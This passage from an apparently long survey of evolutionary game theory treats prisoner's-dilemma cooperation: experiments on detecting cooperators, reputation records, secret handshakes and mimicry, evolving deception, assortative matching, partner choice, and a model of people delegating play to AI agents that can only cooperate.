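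Each person gives off a signal, which is a number that tends to be higher for honest people but also depends on chance. In 鵜野's example, honest people's signals average 3 and range from 1 to 5, and dishonest people's average 2 and range from 0 to 4. Both follow a normal distribution with its tails cut off. Someone with a signal above 4 must be honest, and someone below 1 must be dishonest. In between, the probability that a person with signal S is honest is

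h f_H(S) / (h f_H(S) + (1−h) f_D(S)),

where h is the share of honest people, and f_H and f_D are how common the signal is among honest and dishonest people. A signal of 3 means a 44% chance of honesty if 30% of people are honest, and an 81% chance if 70% are.

An honest person gets 3 from the joint venture if her partner is honest and 1 if he isn't, so she should prefer it to the limited venture if he is at least 50% likely to be honest. The lowest signal she should accept is 2.5 if half of the population are honest, about 3.5 if only a fifth are, and about 1.5 if four fifths are.

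Everybody wants a partner with a high signal, so the people with the highest signals pair up first, then those with the next highest, and so on. A high signal helps even a dishonest person, because it gets him a partner who is probably honest and willing to trust him.

If almost everyone is dishonest, honest people trust only those with signals above 4. About 14% of honest people have such signals. They find each other and get 3, and the rest settle for 2, so honest people average 2.14. Dishonest people average 2. If almost everyone is honest, people trust any signal above 1. Honest people then get 3, but the 86% of dishonest people whose signals are high enough get 4, so dishonest people average about 3.7. Each type therefore does better than the other when it is rare, and if the more successful type becomes more common, the population ends up mixed. With these payoffs and signals, the two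 types do equally well when slightly more than half the population is honest, and both then average about 2.3, compared with the 3 they would all get if everyone were honest.

This result depends heavily on some signals never coming from dishonest people. Suppose instead that even the most honest-looking signal were only nine times as common among honest people as among dishonest ones. If less than a tenth of the population were honest, a person with this signal would still probably be dishonest. No honest person would then trust anyone, everyone would get 2, and honest people would have no advantage to help them spread. Frank assumes that dishonest people can't imitate the signs of honesty perfectly, but this may not stay true if imitators have many generations to improve.

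Inspecting a partner may also reduce a player's payoff. Suppose an honest person can give up 0.2 to identify honest people with certainty. She then pairs with one and gets 2.8. If she instead trusts the first person she meets, and a share h of people are honest, she can expect 3h + (1−h) = 1 + 2h. Inspecting gives her more only if h is below 90%. Above 90%, nobody inspects, so dishonest people exploit their partners and do better than honest ones. Below 90%, every honest person inspects, so dishonest people are left with each other and get 2. The population therefore tends towards 90% honest. If inspecting reduced the payoff by 0.5, it would tend towards 75%.

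Some dishonest people survive even if a careful observer can always spot them, because when they are rare enough, being careful isn't worth the effort.

### Whether people can tell who will cooperate

In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the assumption that people can detect each other's intentions. They put 99 students who didn't know each other into groups of three. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma for payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0. The students could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. Each student then played with the other two and predicted what each of them would do, and the predictions were more accurate than chance.

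"Better than chance" is a weaker claim than it may sound. If 75% of people cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation is right 75% of the time without detecting anything. Researchers therefore have to compare how often predictions are right with how often they would be right by luck if people guessed cooperation equally often.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of Frank, Gilovich and Regan and of two earlier replications, by Jeannette Brosig in 2002 and by Lawrence Reed and colleagues in 2012. The six studies had about 700 participants. Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy with an *odds ratio*, which divides the odds that someone predicts cooperation from a partner who then cooperates by the odds that they predict it from a partner who then defects. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions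 are unrelated to what partners do.

| Study | Participants | Conversation before the game | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
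| All six studies | 702 | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

The pooled result is clearly above 1, but the studies disagree more than chance would explain. The first study by Sparks and colleagues found no ability at all. It also had the largest groups, and Frank and his co-authors had suggested that people judge each other better in small ones. In the third, players learned each other's decisions afterwards, so they had more reason to worry about their reputations. (The analysis leaves out people who announced that they would defect. Their partners always believed them, and were always right to.)

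The participants had a reason to deceive each other, which makes these studies a better test than those where people rate strangers from photographs. But they were less insulated from future consequences than players in a one-shot dilemma. Sparks and colleagues point out that students who have just talked for half an hour with someone at their own university may feel that their reputation is at stake, even if the experimenter has promised anonymity.

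People do worse when they don't know a game is coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them about the game. The students then chose whether to cooperate with each of the others, and earned a dollar for each correct guess about what the others had done to them. They guessed right 109 times out of 206, when they would have got about 108 right by chance. The totals imply that they expected cooperation from 58% of those who cooperated with them and 57% of those who defected.

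In about 87% of these guesses, players expected the other person to treat them as they had treated that person, so they may have been judging others by themselves or making guesses that justified their own choices. Other people who watched videos of the conversations did hardly better. Crossing one's arms, leaning back and touching one's hands or face did not predict selfishness here, though they had in an earlier study.

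These results may differ because only people who know about the game can promise to cooperate, which lets their partners look for signs that they are lying. Reed and colleagues found that people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep their word. This supports Frank's idea that insincerity shows, but not the stronger idea that people can recognise a selfish person in ordinary conversation.

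In one experiment, people did worse than chance at choosing cooperative partners. Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, seated students in two facing groups of seven. The students first played five games with anonymous partners, which measured how cooperative each student was. Later they could choose partners from the other group. In the experiment's two rounds, 23% and 21% of the most cooperative students were chosen by nobody, compared with 7% and 8% of those who had never cooperated. Students who had never cooperated also attracted higher bids when the experimenters auctioned off partners.

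Myagkov and Orbell had expected the choices to be random. In their model, defectors can be more popular only if they are better at seeming trustworthy than cooperators are, and better at it than their partners are at seeing through them. Perhaps people who mean to defect try harder to make a good impression. However, a student watching seven others across a room has much less evidence than one who has talked to somebody for half an hour, so the result is better evidence about first impressions than about acquaintance.

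### Whether that is good enough

Most of these experiments, including the original one, Brosig's, Reed's and Manson's, have payoffs in the same proportions as the running example. Gauthier's condition for them is therefore that p/q exceeds 1 + 1/r.

An odds ratio of 2.19 could mean, for instance, that people expect cooperation from 60% of cooperators and 41% of defectors. If we treat cooperators as constrained maximisers and defectors as straightforward ones, p/q is about 1.5. This is below 2, so constrained maximisers would do worse than straightforward ones even if almost everyone were constrained. With equal numbers of both types, a constrained maximiser would average about 2.1 and a straightforward one 2.4. The true ratio may be lower, because participants tended to expect too much cooperation. If they expected it from 80% of cooperators, the same odds ratio implies that they expected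 it from 65% of defectors, and p/q falls to about 1.2. In Manson's experiment, p/q was 1.02.

A player could raise p/q by cooperating only with people she feels very sure about, as the honest people in Frank's model do when honesty is rare. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that participants were more confident when they were right. But at an odds ratio of 2.19, p/q stays below 2.19 however cautious she is. To reach 2.11, which she needs if 90% of people are constrained, she would have to trust only about 3% of defectors and 6% of cooperators, and she would gain very little. Caution helps much more if, as in Frank's model, some signs of honesty are almost impossible to fake. The experiments measured accuracy across all partners, so they can't rule out such signs.

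The condition is much easier to meet when cooperation is worth more. Suppose T, R, P and S are 11, 10, 2 and 1, so that cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 but raises her partner's by 9. If half the population is constrained, p/q has to exceed only 1.25. With the 60% and 41% given above, a constrained maximiser averages 4.2 and a straightforward one 3.8. With that accuracy and equal numbers of both types, constrained maximisers do better whenever cooperating gives the partner a bit more than five times what the player gives up. The modest ability found in these experiments could therefore make it worthwhile to be trustworthy in dealings where both sides can gain a lot by cooperating and little by cheating, but not in the running example.

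People may also judge their friends more accurately than they judge strangers, but the evidence is limited. In Brosig's experiment, the few participants who already knew each other predicted perfectly. In the first study by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

### When a little noise seems to ruin everything

So far, better detection has always helped cooperators, and near-perfect detection has been nearly as good as perfect. A 1995 result by the economist Kyle Bagwell seems to contradict this. He studied games where one player commits first and the other observes her commitment slightly inaccurately. If every observation is possible after any commitment, and neither player randomises, the only equilibria are those of the game where the second player observes nothing, however rare the errors are.

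In the earlier case, Column moves first and cooperates only if Row has bound herself to copy his move. Suppose that 1% of the time he is wrong about whether she is bound.

There is no equilibrium in which Row always binds herself. If there were, Column would be certain that she was bound, and if she looked free he would attribute it to error and cooperate anyway. Row could then stay free and get 4 by defecting against him, so she would have no reason to bind herself.

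Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that such games also have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players randomise, and that when errors are rare its outcome is close to the one under perfect observation. In this example, Row binds herself 99% of the time. Column always cooperates if she looks bound, and cooperates about 49% of the time if she looks free. When she looks free, she is equally likely to be free and observed correctly (1% × 99%) or bound and observed wrongly (99% × 1%). Column then expects 2 from either move, so he is willing to randomise. Row gets about 2.995 whether she binds herself or not.

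So a small amount of noise barely lowers the players' payoffs, as long as a few people remain uncommitted and others keep watching for that reason. The same was true in Frank's model, where inspection lowered the inspector's payoff. The equilibrium is still odd. When Row looks free, Column must cooperate exactly 49% of the time to keep Row indifferent, but he has no reason of his own to choose that rate. Van Damme and Hurkens defended this equilibrium with a general theory of which equilibrium players would select. The equilibrium in which Row stays free and Column always defects also survives at every level of noise.

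This solution works in the example if Column's error rate is at most a third. At exactly a third, Row is twice as likely to look bound when she is bound as when she is free. The ratio in Gauthier's condition also approaches 2 when nearly everyone is constrained, because in both cases a deceiver gains 2 from being trusted and an honest player gains 1.

### Judging people by what they have done

A person's past choices may be a better guide than her face. In Manson's experiment, over 90% of the students made the same choice towards both partners. Among 88 whose choices the researchers analysed in more detail, 54 cooperated with both partners, 28 defected against both and 6 did one of each. So a student who cooperated with you had a 95% chance of having cooperated with the other partner, and one who defected against you had only a 10% chance. If you used a partner's choice towards the other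 person to predict her choice towards you, your p/q would be nearly 10, compared with about 1 for ten minutes of conversation. In the running example, that ratio is high enough even if only an eighth of the population is constrained.

These students had no reason to think that anyone would use one choice to predict the other. If people know that future partners will look at their record, selfish people also have a reason to cooperate, so a good record is weaker evidence of unselfish preferences. Checking records can still make cooperation rational, however, because people who defect may lose the cooperation of future partners.

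*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) works out when this is enough. In its model, people from a very large population meet in random pairs, and each sees a few of the other's past moves against other partners. Most people maximise their own long-run payoffs, but a few follow fixed habits. Earlier models sustained cooperation among strangers in any prisoner's dilemma, but the mechanisms they relied on fail once a small number of people follow fixed habits.

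The outcome depends on whether temptation, T−R, is greater than the fear of exploitation, P−S. If it is, everybody defects, however many past moves people can see. A player in such a game gains more by defecting against someone likely to cooperate than against someone likely to defect, so anyone willing to cooperate at all is most willing to do so with people who have bad records. Someone who always defects then receives more cooperation than people with better records, and she also exploits everyone who cooperates with her.

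If fear is greater than temptation and people can see at least two of a partner's past moves, cooperation can last. Everyone cooperates with a partner who has no visible defections and defects against one who has two or more. If the partner has exactly one, some people defect and others cooperate. Fear is greater in the game with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and 0, while temptation is greater in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The two are equal in the running example, so it falls on the border between these cases.

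Seeing only one past move is also enough if fear is greater than temptation (T−R) and temptation is no more than R−P. If temptation is larger than R−P, a player who always defects does too well, because others have to forgive a single visible defection fairly often.

More information doesn't always help. If people see what both players did in a partner's past games, or only whether there was a conflict, cooperation lasts only if exploiting a cooperator gains a player less than half of what it costs the victim (T−R < (R−S)/2). When outsiders see only that there was a conflict, it damages the victim's record as well as the exploiter's. If the temptation is large, future partners have to punish more than half of the players with such records to deter exploitation. This punishes many victims and creates new conflicts, so defection spreads through the population.

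The best records show only how a person behaved towards partners who cooperated. Heller and Mohlin prove that such records can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, because people can defect against a likely defector without damaging their own reputation. Constrained maximisers and players with MacIntosh's preferences need these records even more than other people. They defect against selfish partners on principle, so a simple list of their past moves would make them look selfish too if they had met many such partners.

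Most of the cooperators in this model haven't changed their preferences. They cooperate because they would lose future partners' cooperation if they defected, which makes their situation closer to a repeated game than to a one-shot dilemma. A good record is therefore least useful when someone has no future partners to worry about. Gauthier's farmer, who is about to retire to Florida, may have returned every favour for forty years. If he did so only to keep his neighbours' help, his record gives them no reason to expect him to return the last favour.

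## Which preferences survive when they compete over time

So far Row has been choosing what to want, but most people never choose their basic preferences. They may have them only because people with such preferences did well in the past. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way of studying this, which Güth later named the *indirect evolutionary approach*. People in these models have different utility functions, and each person maximises her own. The original payoffs then determine which utility functions become more common. Someone may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting her partner, but her preferences spread only if she gets more of the original payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 than people with other preferences do.

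Preferences can spread through imitation rather than genes. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, describe newcomers who each copy a "mentor" and are more likely to pick a successful one. Like most researchers in this field, they assume that people adapt their behaviour to those around them much faster than the mix of preferences changes.

Row chose her preferences by looking ahead and judging the result against the preferences she already had. Nobody does this in an evolutionary model, so a preference can spread even if nobody would have chosen it, or may never appear even if everybody would have been wise to choose it.

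On the other hand, cooperative preferences can spread without anyone being confident that others will adopt them. Row had only a weak reason to adopt the assurance ordering first, because she would gain only if Column adopted it too. Suppose instead that a share x of a large population has this ordering, that everyone can see who has it, and that those who have it cooperate only with each other. They average 2 + x, while selfish people get 2, so the ordering spreads even if only one person in a thousand has it at first. But if having the ordering lowers a person's payoff by 0.1, it dies out unless chance first raises x above 10%.

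### What people can see of each other

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies this process for two-player games in general. In the model, people meet at random and may have any utility function over the outcomes. The probability that they see their partner's preferences can be anything from 0 to 1.

If preferences are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the running example means mutual cooperation. Defection can't last because a few visible cooperators would do better than the defectors around them. But some cooperative preferences also fail to last. Suppose everyone is a conditional cooperator with a bonus of 2, and so cooperates with anyone at least 50% likely to cooperate. They will still cooperate with a newcomer who visibly defects 40% of the time. She averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, while the others get 3, so her preferences spread.

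With a bonus of exactly 1, people are indifferent between cooperating with someone who is certain to cooperate and exploiting him, so the slightest chance that he will defect makes them defect. They would all defect against the newcomer, who would average only 1.4. These are the coarse preferences that treat 3 and 4 as equally good. A population that has them is hard to exploit, even though they are fragile in a single player.

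Dekel and colleagues find that if preferences are never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so in the dilemma everyone defects. Conditional cooperators can still survive indefinitely alongside selfish players, because when they expect defection they also defect and get the same payoff of 2 as everyone else.

In the intermediate case, suppose each player sees the other's preferences with probability p, independently of what the other sees. In a population that cooperates with everyone except recognised defectors, a defector gets 2 when his partner recognises him and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 2p on average. Cooperators get 3, so they do better only if p exceeds (T−R)/(T−P) = 1/2. The discount factor had to reach the same value to sustain cooperation in the repeated game, because recognition lowers a defector's payoff here just as later punishment did there.

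A population of defectors is vulnerable at much lower values of p. Suppose a few newcomers cooperate only with partners they recognise as their own kind. They get 2 from the defectors and an average of 2 + p from each other, so they do better than the defectors even if p is tiny. In the running example, neither universal cooperation nor universal defection is stable when p is between 0 and 1/2. Dekel and colleagues found more generally that an equilibrium can be stable when preferences are hidden but unstable if people see them even very rarely.

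However, this works only if the newcomers have extreme preferences. If p is 10%, someone who recognises a fellow newcomer knows that there is only a 10% chance that he has recognised her too, so she cooperates only if her bonus is at least 10. The result also depends on the rare observations being completely reliable. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if people instead get almost uninformative signals, every strict equilibrium (one where each player would do worse by changing her move, as in mutual defection) stays stable, however often the signals arrive. The experiments on detecting cooperators mostly suggest that people get weak hints rather than occasional certainty, so they give little support to the idea that rare glimpses of other people's motives would be enough to end universal defection.

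### When altruism is the only trait that evolves

The newcomers above could have any utility function. Salahshour and Couzin restricted preferences to additive altruism, in which people differ only in the weight they give to their partner's payoff. They simulated 10,000 people who could see each other's weights perfectly. Everyone began selfish, and one child in a thousand got a random new weight instead of its parent's.

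Cooperation evolved in the prisoner's dilemma only if R + P was greater than T + S. This is the condition for a moderate altruist to be a conditional cooperator, and conditional cooperators stop defectors from taking over. It holds for the payoffs 5, 4, 3, 0 but not for 5, 3, 1, 0. It also fails in the running example, where both sums are 5, so altruism can't become established there.

Even where cooperation evolved, it was never stable. Conditional cooperators sometimes failed to cooperate with each other, so once defectors were rare, unconditional cooperators did slightly better and replaced them. This let defectors multiply until conditional cooperators again had the advantage. Placing people on a grid, where they met only their neighbours, weakened this cycle but made little difference to how much they cooperated.

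Dekel and colleagues' finding that visible preferences produce lasting cooperation may not apply to the running example, because their newcomers can acquire preferences that no degree of additive altruism produces, such as a bonus for mutual cooperation. How much visible preferences help therefore depends on which preferences arise.

### Handshakes and mimics

Newcomers who want to cooperate only with each other need a way to recognise each other. In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described how they could use a mark or message, now known as the *secret handshake*. People with the mark cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. The existing defectors gain nothing by learning what the mark means, since defecting is already their best reply. Newcomers get 2 when they meet a defector, the same as defectors get from each other, and 3 when they meet another newcomer.

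Heller and Mohlin report two ways a handshake can fail. The residents may already use every available signal, leaving the newcomers without one of their own, or they may react to the new signal in a way that harms the newcomers. The second can't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, because a newcomer who defects against the residents gets at least 2 whatever the residents do.

The greater danger is that someone copies the mark and then defects. Let h be the share of the population that uses the handshake honestly, and m the share of mimics. Honest users average 2 + h − m, mimics 2 + 2h, and unmarked defectors 2. If h is 10% and m is 5%, the averages are 2.05, 2.2 and 2. Mimics always do better than honest users, and once they outnumber them, honest users do worse than unmarked defectors. The mark soon stops signaling cooperation and everyone defects, though a new mark can start the process again.

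Robson and Larry Samuelson made this point against the whole indirect approach in 2011. Models in which visible preferences bring cooperation usually rely on facial expressions and other signs of emotion, but those signs, and their connection with real feelings, evolved too. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible," they wrote, since animals mimic each other and people make a living by misleading others about their intentions. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, makes the general objection that whenever visible preferences differ from the original payoffs, someone could do better by appearing to have those preferences while caring only about the payoffs. A satisfactory model must therefore let the signals evolve along with the preferences.

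### When the ability to deceive evolves too

Heller and Mohlin take a step towards such a model. In theirs, people inherit a level of cunning as well as a utility function. The lowest level doesn't reduce a person's payoff, but each higher level reduces it by more, since someone who practises deception has less time to learn other useful skills. When two people of different levels meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she knows exactly what he wants and can make him believe whatever she likes about her next move. If she fails, or if both have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

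Deception is powerful here by design. Each deceiver tells a different story, so victims don't hear any one story often enough to learn to be suspicious of it.

Suppose everyone cooperates and has the lowest level of cunning. A more cunning newcomer gets 4 when she deceives her partner and at most 3 when she fails. If her cunning lowers her payoff by k and works with probability q, she averages at most 3 + q − k, so she gains only if q is greater than k. Heller and Mohlin express this condition using the *effective cost of deception*, the lowest value of k/q at any level. Cooperation is stable only if T−R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, is smaller than this cost. The table gives an example.

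| Level of cunning | Payoff given up (k) | Chance of deceiving the lowest level (q) | k/q | Average among cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | – | 3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 25% | 1.2 | 2.95 |
| Third | 0.6 | 80% | 0.75 | 3.2 |

If only the first two levels exist, the effective cost is 1.2, which is more than the gain of 1, so cooperation lasts and nobody becomes cunning. Adding the third level lowers the effective cost to 0.75, and cooperation collapses. Universal defection isn't stable either, because equally cunning people can still recognise each other and cooperate. The population therefore never settles, and one would expect an arms race in deceiving and detecting.

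This answers part of Robson and Samuelson's objection. Mimics can appear, and cooperation survives them if deceiving people is difficult enough. But this assumes that people at the same level of cunning see each other's preferences perfectly. A mimic who needed no more cunning than her victims would still ruin the handshake. Heller and Mohlin acknowledge that much depends on what people can observe when nobody deceives anyone.

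### Fixed acts and the cost of thinking

Preferences that benefit people by influencing others may have to compete with a simpler strategy, which is to commit visibly to one act, whatever one's partner is like. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out that most evolutionary models let people differ only in what they want and assume that everyone responds optimally to everyone else. Their model adds people who use the simpler strategy.

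In their main example, which is not a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose an amount of effort, and one player's effort makes the other's more productive. Suppose each player's payoff is her own effort multiplied by (12 + half the other's effort − her own effort). Two selfish players choose 8 and get 64 each. If the players can see each other's preferences, the stable degree of altruism gives the other's payoff a third as much weight as one's own. Two such altruists choose 9 and get 67.5 each. Altruism benefits each player because her partner, knowing she will work harder, does best to work harder too.

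A player who commits to 9 has the same effect on an altruist, who replies with 9. Both get 67.5, so altruists no longer have an advantage over her. If it takes even a little mental effort to work out what a partner wants and how to respond, the player who always chooses 9 does better. But once most people always choose 9, someone who always chooses 8.25 does better than they do. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the only stable strategy is then to choose 8 every time, as selfish players do.

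The equivalent in the prisoner's dilemma is always defecting. The complexity of secret handshakes also protects a population of defectors from them, because newcomers have to look for the mark and remember two ways of behaving. If this lowers their payoff by 0.1, the handshake helps them only when more than a tenth of the population already uses it.

Altruists can gain an advantage over people with fixed acts when they play many different games. Someone with fixed acts has to learn a separate act for each game, while an altruist can apply one preference to all of them. Suppose each thing learned lowers a person's payoff by 0.05. Learning ten fixed acts then lowers it by 0.5, and learning one degree of altruism lowers it by only 0.05, so the altruist keeps her advantage as long as the thinking she has to do lowers her payoff by less than 0.45. In simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, altruistic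 preferences evolved again when this sort of penalty was large enough, as did spiteful preferences in games where one player's effort harms the other.

### Meeting one's own kind

All these models pair people at random. If cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, they can do well even when nobody sees anybody's preferences. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) measures this tendency with an *index of assortativity*. For a rare type, the index is roughly the added probability, compared with random pairing, of meeting one's own type. It is 0 when pairing is random and 1 when people meet only their own type.

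Let the index be σ. A few cooperators in a population of defectors average 3σ + (1−σ) = 1 + 2σ, which is more than the defectors' 2 only if σ is above 1/2. A few defectors in a population of cooperators average 2σ + 4(1−σ) = 4 − 2σ, which is more than the cooperators' 3 only if σ is below 1/2. So in the running example, defection survives when σ is below 1/2 and cooperation survives when it is above 1/2.

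This is the same gap of 50 percentage points that an evidential decision theorist needed before she would cooperate. Here, causal theorists can also accept this condition, because it concerns only whether cooperators get higher payoffs on average, not whether anyone has a reason to cooperate.

The preferences that Alger and Weibull find stable are partly moral. A person with such preferences gives weight 1−k to her own payoff and weight k to the payoff she would get if her partner did the same as she does. The second part is modelled on Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow. In the running example, if her partner cooperates, she values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 4(1−k) + 2k = 4 − 2k. If he defects, she values cooperating at (1−k) + 3k = 1 + 2k and defecting at 2. Either way, she cooperates if k is above 1/2.

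Alger and Weibull prove that the stable value of k is σ. A rare newcomer meets her own kind with probability σ. On average, she therefore earns σ times what her behaviour would earn if her partner copied it, plus 1−σ times what it earns against the existing population. Someone with k = σ already maximises this sum, so no newcomer can earn more by behaving differently.

The change from defection to cooperation is more gradual in some other dilemmas. With Alger and Weibull's payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, people always defect if k is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. Between these values they cooperate some of the time, for instance two thirds of the time if k is 1/2. Additive altruism has the same two cutoffs.

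An index of 1/2 is very high. Suppose children copy the preferences of one parent, chosen at random, and parents don't choose each other for their preferences. Two siblings then have a 50% chance of copying the same parent, which gives an index of 1/2. Even siblings would therefore only just reach the threshold in the running example, and strangers would fall well short of it. If each child instead has a 20% chance of copying a random member of society, the index for siblings falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.32. People with k = 0.3 would defect here just as selfish people do, though their slight morality could make a difference in games where people choose how much to contribute.

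### Choosing one's partners

In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), people can leave their partners, and whom they want as a partner determines the degree of assortativity. A set of pairs is stable if each pair has an agreement that both partners want to keep, and no two people would both rather leave their partners and make an agreement with each other.

Caring about the total payoff isn't always enough to do well under these rules. In a dilemma with payoffs of 7, 3, 2 and 1, exploitation produces a total of 8 and mutual cooperation only 6. Someone who cares only about the total is content to let a selfish partner exploit her, so she gets 1 and he gets 7. She has no reason to leave, since no other partner could produce a higher total.

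Wang and Wu find two kinds of preferences that avoid both this trap and the defection of selfish pairs:

- *Morally constrained selfish* people insist first on producing the highest total, and only then care about their own share. If one of them is getting 1, she can leave with another of her kind and toss a coin for who exploits whom, which gives each an average of 4.
- *Parochial efficient* people value only partnerships with their own kind, and within these they want the highest total.

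Both kinds do at least as well as any competitor when preferences are visible. When preferences are hidden, the first kind can fail, because someone with a bad partner can't tell whether the next one shares her values. He may treat her worse, so she may stay. A parochial person gets nothing she values from outsiders, so she has nothing to lose by trying a new partner. In Wang and Wu's model, people carry visible labels whose meaning must match the pairings that form, and parochial people end up sharing labels only with others who produce the highest total.

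This contrasts sharply with Dekel and colleagues' finding that hidden preferences lead to defection. But Wang and Wu describe where people end up, not how they get there, and in their model nobody loses anything by searching. They suggest informally that people could learn others' preferences by watching who leaves whom and how the new pairs behave. A person's history of partnerships would then gradually reveal their hidden preferences. The resulting cooperation is also rather narrow. Parochial people see no value in dealing with anyone outside their group, whereas MacIntosh's players would at least like to cooperate with more people.

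### Delegating to an AI that cannot defect

Ao and Wu ask what happens to people's preferences when commitment becomes easy to obtain. Their population is a mix of selfish people and conditional cooperators, and nobody can see who is which. Before playing, each person chooses either a "moral" AI agent, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which does whatever its user wants. Each player then sees which kind the other chose. Developers already publish different rules for their models, and under the Agent2Agent protocol an AI agent identifies itself and its provider to other agents. The protocol doesn't yet certify what an agent will refuse to do.

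Conditional cooperators with a bonus of 2 value mutual cooperation at 5. Without AI, they can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. Suppose they make up a smaller share, x, so everyone defects. If one of them switches to the moral AI, other conditional cooperators see that she is bound to cooperate and cooperate with her, which raises her utility in those meetings from 2 to 5. Selfish people exploit her, which lowers her utility in meetings with them from 2 to 1. She gains overall if 3x is greater than 1−x, that is, if x is above 1/4. In general, the threshold is (P−S)/(R+b−S).

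Between 1/4 and 1/2, then, the moral AI produces cooperation that wouldn't otherwise occur. A selfish person can't profit by mimicking its users, because anyone who adopts the AI is bound to cooperate. This removes the mimics that made the secret handshake fail, but the AI's users can still be exploited by people who openly remain free to defect.

Suppose x is 40%. Half of the conditional cooperators then adopt the moral AI. The other half don't, because they can already cooperate with its users while protecting themselves from selfish people. The table shows what each group gets under the original payoffs.

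| | Against a moral-AI user (20%) | Against another conditional cooperator (20%) | Against a selfish person (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator with moral AI** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| **Conditional cooperator without it** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| **Selfish person** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |

Both groups of conditional cooperators are better off by their own preferences, averaging 2.6 with the bonus, compared with 2 when everyone defected. By the original payoffs, however, they still average 2, while selfish people have risen from 2 to 2.4. Since the original payoffs determine which preferences spread, conditional cooperators become rarer.

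As the share of conditional cooperators falls, fewer of them adopt the AI. At 1/4 nobody uses it, everyone defects again, and the decline stops. Without the AI, the share would have stayed at 40%, because people who all defect get the same payoff. So the AI brings some cooperation for a while but leaves fewer people who want to cooperate. A population that starts above 1/2 also ends at 1/4. Without the AI, its decline would have stopped at 1/2 or earlier, because at 1/2 there are too few conditional cooperators for them to trust strangers.

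Ao and Wu contrast this with an argument by Dan Hendrycks that unconstrained AI systems may outcompete constrained ones because they have more options. In their model, people want the moral AI because it has fewer options, and it disappears only because using it reduces the number of people who want it.

Small imperfections change where the decline stops. If people notice which AI their partner uses only 80% of the time, the threshold for adopting the moral AI rises from 25% to about 31%. An unnoticed commitment exposes its user to exploitation without winning cooperation, so people give it up sooner and more conditional cooperators survive. This calculation requires people to notice at least half of the time. If everyone can see the commitment but it fails 10% of the time and leaves the user free to choose, the threshold falls to just under 24%. Other people still trust the AI, and its users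 can sometimes defend themselves against a defector, so they keep using it longer and fewer conditional cooperators survive than with a perfect AI.

Letting people refuse to play makes more difference. Suppose either player can walk away after seeing the other's AI, in which case both get 1.5. There is now an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise they would get 1.5 instead of 3. Everyone earns the same, so conditional cooperators stop declining. In other equilibria, selfish people still do better. Some of these exist when conditional cooperators make up as little as an eighth of the population, a share at which nobody would use the moral AI if players couldn't refuse. Ao and Wu don't predict which equilibrium people would reach.

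The decline depends on the AI having to cooperate even with someone who has visibly kept the option to defect. CliqueBot and PrudentBot don't have to do this. If people could choose between full discretion and an AI that cooperated only with copies of itself, those who chose the AI would get 3 from each other and lose nothing to anyone else. Selfish people would have as much reason to adopt it as conditional cooperators, and neither type would have an advantage over the other.
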